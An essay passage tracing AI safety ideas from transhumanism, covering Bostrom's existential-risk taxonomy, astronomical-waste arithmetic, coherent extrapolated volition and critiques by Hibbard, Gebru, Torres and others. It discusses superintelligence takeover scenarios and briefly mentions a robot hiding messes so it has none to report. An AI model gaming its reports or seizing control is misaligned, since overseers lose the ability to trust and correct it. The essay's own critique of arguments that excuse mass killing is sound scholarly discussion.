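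The institute had published its guidelines on Friendly AI on 14 June 2001, a day before *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind them. It modelled them on the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines of the previous year. Both sets asked developers to build safety into their designs without waiting for a law. The AI guidelines condensed the design in *Creating Friendly AI* into a few recommendations. One, called "controlled ascent", was that an AI that suddenly began improving much faster should pause so its programmers could check it.

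Drexler, then Foresight's chairman, praised the work. But the comparison with nanotechnology was not very close, because an engineer could check whether a replicator needed an artificial chemical to copy itself, while nobody knew how to confirm by inspecting an AI that Friendliness was its ultimate goal.

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) complained that the institute ignored politics. The institute had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It trusted instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle the problem. But researchers who are able to handle a danger may not choose to. The physicists at Los Alamos were among the brightest in the world, and they built the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Hibbard on regulation. In 2023 he called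 for governments to ban the training of the most powerful AI systems worldwide.

### What the idea of existential risk protects

Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on human extinction at a Foresight gathering in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the paper might become a Foresight white paper. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is a personal loss that the owner can recover from, while a genocide is terminal for one people. An existential risk is global and terminal, because its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

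This definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. It protects intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include uploads, enhanced people and machines, and it protects what that life might become. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes:

| Class | What happens | Could biological humans survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | No |
| Crunch | Humans live on but never become posthuman | Yes |
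| Shriek | Posthumans realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Possibly |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything people value | Possibly |

If everyone chose to become posthuman and flourished, the outcome would not fall into any of these classes, even though no biological humans would remain. A crunch, by contrast, is a disaster even if people live peacefully for a million years. In one of Bostrom's examples, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and permanently stops technological progress.

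Relinquishment could therefore also be a catastrophe. If Joy had persuaded everyone to give up AI and nanotechnology permanently, people might have been much safer from extinction but still have lost most of what mattered by this definition. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's planning. But he wrote that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, which follows from counting a permanent lack of technology as a disaster.

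Whether a happy human civilisation that never becomes posthuman belongs in the same category as extinction depends on how much better posthuman life would be. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) argued that the limits of people's brains may cut them off from extremely valuable ways of living, much as chimpanzees are cut off from philosophy. He is right that people can't rule this out. That is a good reason to keep the option of becoming posthuman open and explore it carefully, but a much weaker reason to class never taking it with extinction.

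It is also unclear how the definition applies to Moravec's robots. If conscious, happy machines killed everyone painlessly and went on to fill the galaxy with art and science, Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived and might have fulfilled its potential. Bostrom noticed part of the problem. He wrote that many people would think a posthuman world desirable only if it included as many as possible of those now alive, but he left the question open. If they are right, killing everyone would be a shriek, but so would a smooth transition that came eighty years later, after nearly everyone now alive had died of old age.

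Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods made a different objection in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They think Bostrom set the threshold for existential disaster unnecessarily high and demoted violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom wrote that an endurable disaster could still be horrible and unacceptable, but he also called the worst wars and plagues of history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The objection is strongest against Maxipok, his rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who followed this rule strictly would spend nothing on preventing a genocide if the money could instead lower the risk of extinction very slightly. Bostrom said the rule was not absolute, but he gave no way of deciding when to break it.

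### Which technologies should come first?

Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that people probably can't stop a technology with great commercial value, but he thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. His policy of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

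If terrorists could make a new virus in 2030 but doctors had no vaccine until 2035, people would be defenceless for five years. Delaying the virus by two years and bringing the vaccine forward by three would close the gap without permanently banning anything. The policy is therefore less restrictive than relinquishment, but someone still has to predict which technologies will protect more than they harm.

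Bostrom placed a badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list of possible "bangs", or sudden disasters that cause extinction, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Yet he also wanted superintelligence to be developed before nanotechnology because, as Yudkowsky also argued, it could help people cope with nanotechnology's dangers. He allowed an exception if uploading turned out to be the best route to superintelligence, since nanotechnology would make uploading easier.

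Molecular nanotechnology did not arrive, so this reason for hurrying no longer applies, but a friendly superintelligence could still help against engineered diseases or nuclear war.

Many AI safety researchers now apply the same policy within AI. They want methods for understanding and controlling models to advance faster than the models' abilities, but the same work often advances both. For example, companies trained chatbots on human ratings to make them less harmful, which also made them much more useful, and their popularity attracted money for building more powerful ones.

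Bostrom considered force as well as timing. He thought that if a country refused to regulate molecular assemblers, others might have to force it to, with a preemptive attack as a last resort. In 2023 Yudkowsky similarly wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Extropians who distrusted all central power would have opposed both proposals.

### How much delay is safety worth?

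Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins like an argument for haste. In a passage quoted by Gleiberman (2023) in *Effective Altruism*, Bostrom claims that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would create more than 10²⁹ additional human lives.

Most of these "human" lives would not be biological. Bostrom assumed that there are 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster of galaxies, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷:

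10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each mind lives for a century, or about 3 billion seconds, a one-second delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives. That is close enough to Bostrom's figure, given such rough assumptions. Even if every biological human now alive survived, they would be a tiny fraction of this population.

Bostrom wrote that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He argued that it matters more than settling space quickly, even to someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and delay wastes only a small share of the total. If settlers could use the stars for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of the value, but extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore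 be worth a delay of ten million years.

This changes the answer to More's objection that relinquishment would lead to deaths. If only people then alive count, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. If all those future lives count too, and the stars last a billion years, the delay has to lower the risk by only one part in a hundred million. Almost any delay that makes AI safer would then be worthwhile. A utilitarian could still favour speed if delay made extinction more likely, as Yudkowsky had thought it would.

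The same arithmetic can be used to justify terrible acts. If killing everyone alive made a huge posthuman civilisation slightly more probable, eight billion deaths would count for almost nothing against 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion. He addressed the argument to utilitarians, and he also considered the view that only people who already exist matter. On that view, speed matters too, because people alive now must live long enough to benefit.

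Many philosophers also deny that anyone loses out when a possible person never exists. If they are right, empty galaxies are not a waste. These philosophers would still have ample reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone, but no reason to give up ten million years of human history to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

### Letting humanity's better judgment decide

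Avoiding extinction leaves open who should decide what comes next. If a few people chose the goals of the first superintelligence, everyone might have to live by their values permanently. Bostrom counted this as a possible "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk. In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid it, which he first called collective volition and then coherent extrapolated volition.

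Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would decide if they knew more and better understood what influences their decisions, as Bostrom (2005) explained in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. He did not want programmers to write a list of goals for it. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knows this would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do something similar for everyone's deepest wishes, including wishes they would have only after long reflection and discussion.

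Yudkowsky's proposed AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed, or "cohered". He wanted it to need much more agreement to act than to refrain from acting, so that it would not impose the plans of a narrow majority. He also hoped to remove a motive for war, because people would have a reason to fight over who programmed the AI if the programmers gave it their own values. A Christian and an atheist could both support an AI that followed humanity's better-informed wishes, if each expected better-informed people to agree with them.

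The proposal leaves the future of the species open. The AI would help people become posthuman if that is what they would want on reflection, or protect them if they would rather keep the Earth for biological humans. In 1998, by contrast, Yudkowsky was prepared to let a superintelligence's own morality decide whether to use everyone for spare atoms.

Nobody knows how to write such a program. On his website, Yudkowsky describes the essay only as an attempt to say what people might want from a Friendly AI if they already knew how to build one. A 2013 version of the encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* noted that the institute was still trying to make the idea precise enough to specify formally.

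The article also pointed out that extrapolation has to start from present-day humans. This excludes animals and people not yet born, although the AI's decisions would affect both. Including future uploads would create another problem, because someone could copy himself a billion times to gain more influence.

People's improved wishes might also conflict. Suppose one third of humanity ranks remaining biological first, enhancement second and uploading last. Another third ranks enhancement first, uploading second and remaining biological last. The rest rank uploading first, remaining biological second and enhancement last. Then two thirds prefer remaining biological to enhancement, two thirds prefer enhancement to uploading, and two thirds prefer uploading to remaining biological. Whatever the AI chose, two thirds of people would prefer another option. The AI could decline to act, but then whoever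 had the most power would again decide what succeeds humanity.

Even one person's wishes may have no single improved version, because that person might reach a different conclusion after meeting the arguments in a different order or talking to different people. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use its initial rules for extrapolating people's wishes to work out which rules wiser people would choose, and then switch to those. This could correct some of the programmers' mistakes, but different initial rules might still lead to different final ones.

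In the hardest case, the AI reports that wiser people would want humanity to end. People today would have no good way to tell whether this was a great moral discovery or a programming error. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome and veto it. A veto might prevent an obvious disaster, but it would give the final decision to a single unimproved human, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

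Goertzel suggested a more modest machine, an "AI Nanny" only slightly more intelligent than people. It would watch for dangerous technology and delay more powerful AI until people knew how to make that AI safe. The nanny would need enormous powers of surveillance, and people would still have to make the nanny itself safe.

### Did the ideology change?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the social harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support transhumanism, think the underlying project never changed. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) describes a family of ideologies running from transhumanism and Extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be a key moral priority, and traces it back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it mostly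 share the hope of a posthuman utopia that a superintelligence would make possible.

Bostrom's writing provides some direct evidence for the link with eugenics. Like earlier eugenicists, he worried about "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until the species became less intelligent, and he listed these among his possible crunches. He thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before it had much effect. In his 2005 history, he also condemned the forced sterilisations and murders of earlier eugenics programmes.

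Gleiberman argues that effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with one's money and time, is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She thinks its leaders talk about safety, and admit some dangers, to protect the project from stronger attacks. She cites Hughes's 2002 essay, which advised transhumanists to win public support by promising safety and fairness. She also quotes the Singularity Institute asking donors that year whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, an appeal much like those effective altruists made later. The institute was certainly seeking donors at the time, since Yudkowsky (2002) announced a new page titled "Why Small Donations Matter" in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*.

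These documents show that talking about safety could be useful, but they don't show that Yudkowsky's fears were a tactic. He told the Extropians in 1998 that superintelligences might take people apart, which was unlikely to make his project more attractive. He has also demanded that governments stop AI, which is hard to reconcile with trying to protect it from its critics.

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier emphasises transhumanists' shift from the Extropians' vision of unlimited growth to a concern with existential threats. Her account fits the Singularity Institute well, since its founders wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible in 2000 but by 2013 mainly wanted to prevent it from going wrong.

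Taillandier's account and Gebru and Torres's are easier to reconcile than they may seem. The hope for a posthuman future lasted, but opinions about the danger of AI, how fast to develop it and the role of government changed a great deal. The shared hope will matter most to someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue indefinitely, while someone who wants to survive the next twenty years will care more about whether people are hurrying AI or trying to stop it.

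Defenders of transhumanism reply that choosing to become posthuman is nothing like extermination. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that someone could painlessly kill all six billion people and replace them with six billion very similar ones. He thought people should strongly resist this because "Human beings are not disposable." For the same reason, he wanted everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman, rather than have new beings simply take over from the existing population, as in Moravec's takeover.

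Choice alone does not remove the worry about obsolescence. In Hanson's scenario, uploads choose to make every copy of themselves, and biological workers still lose their jobs. If most people became posthuman, those who refused might no longer be able to afford land or influence the law. The appeal to choice works only if people can refuse and still live well, which would require lasting protection for a weak minority.

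### Torres and the book of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop the race to build one. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres accepts much of this but accuses them of hiding what they want.

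The accusation rests on a distinction between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, whether or not anything succeeds it, and "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres claims that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and that superintelligence under human control would therefore also end our species.

Torres has strong evidence about Yudkowsky. In late 2024, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about being replaced by a better organism, but worried "that the organism won't be better". Later, in a conversation with Faggella, he imagined having to sacrifice all of humanity to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. If that were the only way, and it were reliable, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that people do not face this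 trade-off, but his position still goes well beyond defending voluntary change, because the sacrifice would kill people who never agreed to it.

Other quotations support Torres less well. Yudkowsky also imagined clearing the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, which Torres takes to mean eliminating our species. But in the same conversation he said he could see the case for letting people choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains. He was more doubtful about having human children once people could have "transhuman" ones. If everyone shared his doubts, *Homo sapiens* would eventually disappear without anyone being killed. Torres would still consider that a great loss, but it would not be a disaster by Bostrom's definition.

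The institute was open about the plan. Torres quotes a 2024 report in which it wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Readers of the book might reasonably want to know this, but the book's argument about present AI does not depend on it, because the danger of building a superintelligence in the next few years is the same whatever the authors hope for afterwards.

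Torres wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want one that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The two sides could campaign together for years before their disagreement mattered.

### Influence and resemblance

The links between the transhumanists and the first AI safety organisations are well documented. Yudkowsky signed the post announcing *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), his theory of how to build a seed AI, as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of Foresight. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins in his 2002 paper and cited an early draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2005, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which made existential risk an academic subject.

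According to Timelines, the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. The EA Forum reports that by July 2022 the institute had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Donors did not necessarily share the founders' beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to create Open Philanthropy, had publicly explained in 2012 why his charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the institute. In 2011 he had discussed its work with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, joined their first phone call.

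These views also influenced people who were building AI. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, and one remark can't prove why OpenAI was founded. But if Altman was even partly right, warnings about superintelligence helped start the race to build it, which Yudkowsky now wants to stop.

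Shared hopes are weaker evidence of influence, because a researcher who agrees with Max More in wanting AI to cure ageing and spread life through space may have taken these ideas from medicine or science fiction. Concern for people in the distant future also has sources outside transhumanism. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. Bostrom drew on John Leslie's book about human extinction and Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy, neither of which came out of the Extropian movement.

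People feared uncontrollable machines before transhumanists did. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would probably outstrip human powers and eventually take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This is the problem later called Friendly AI, and Wiener described it forty years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

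Much of today's technical safety work comes from ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and five colleagues, discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or from covering up messes so that it has none to report. Some of them knew the older debate well, but engineers would have to solve these problems even if nobody had wanted to become posthuman.
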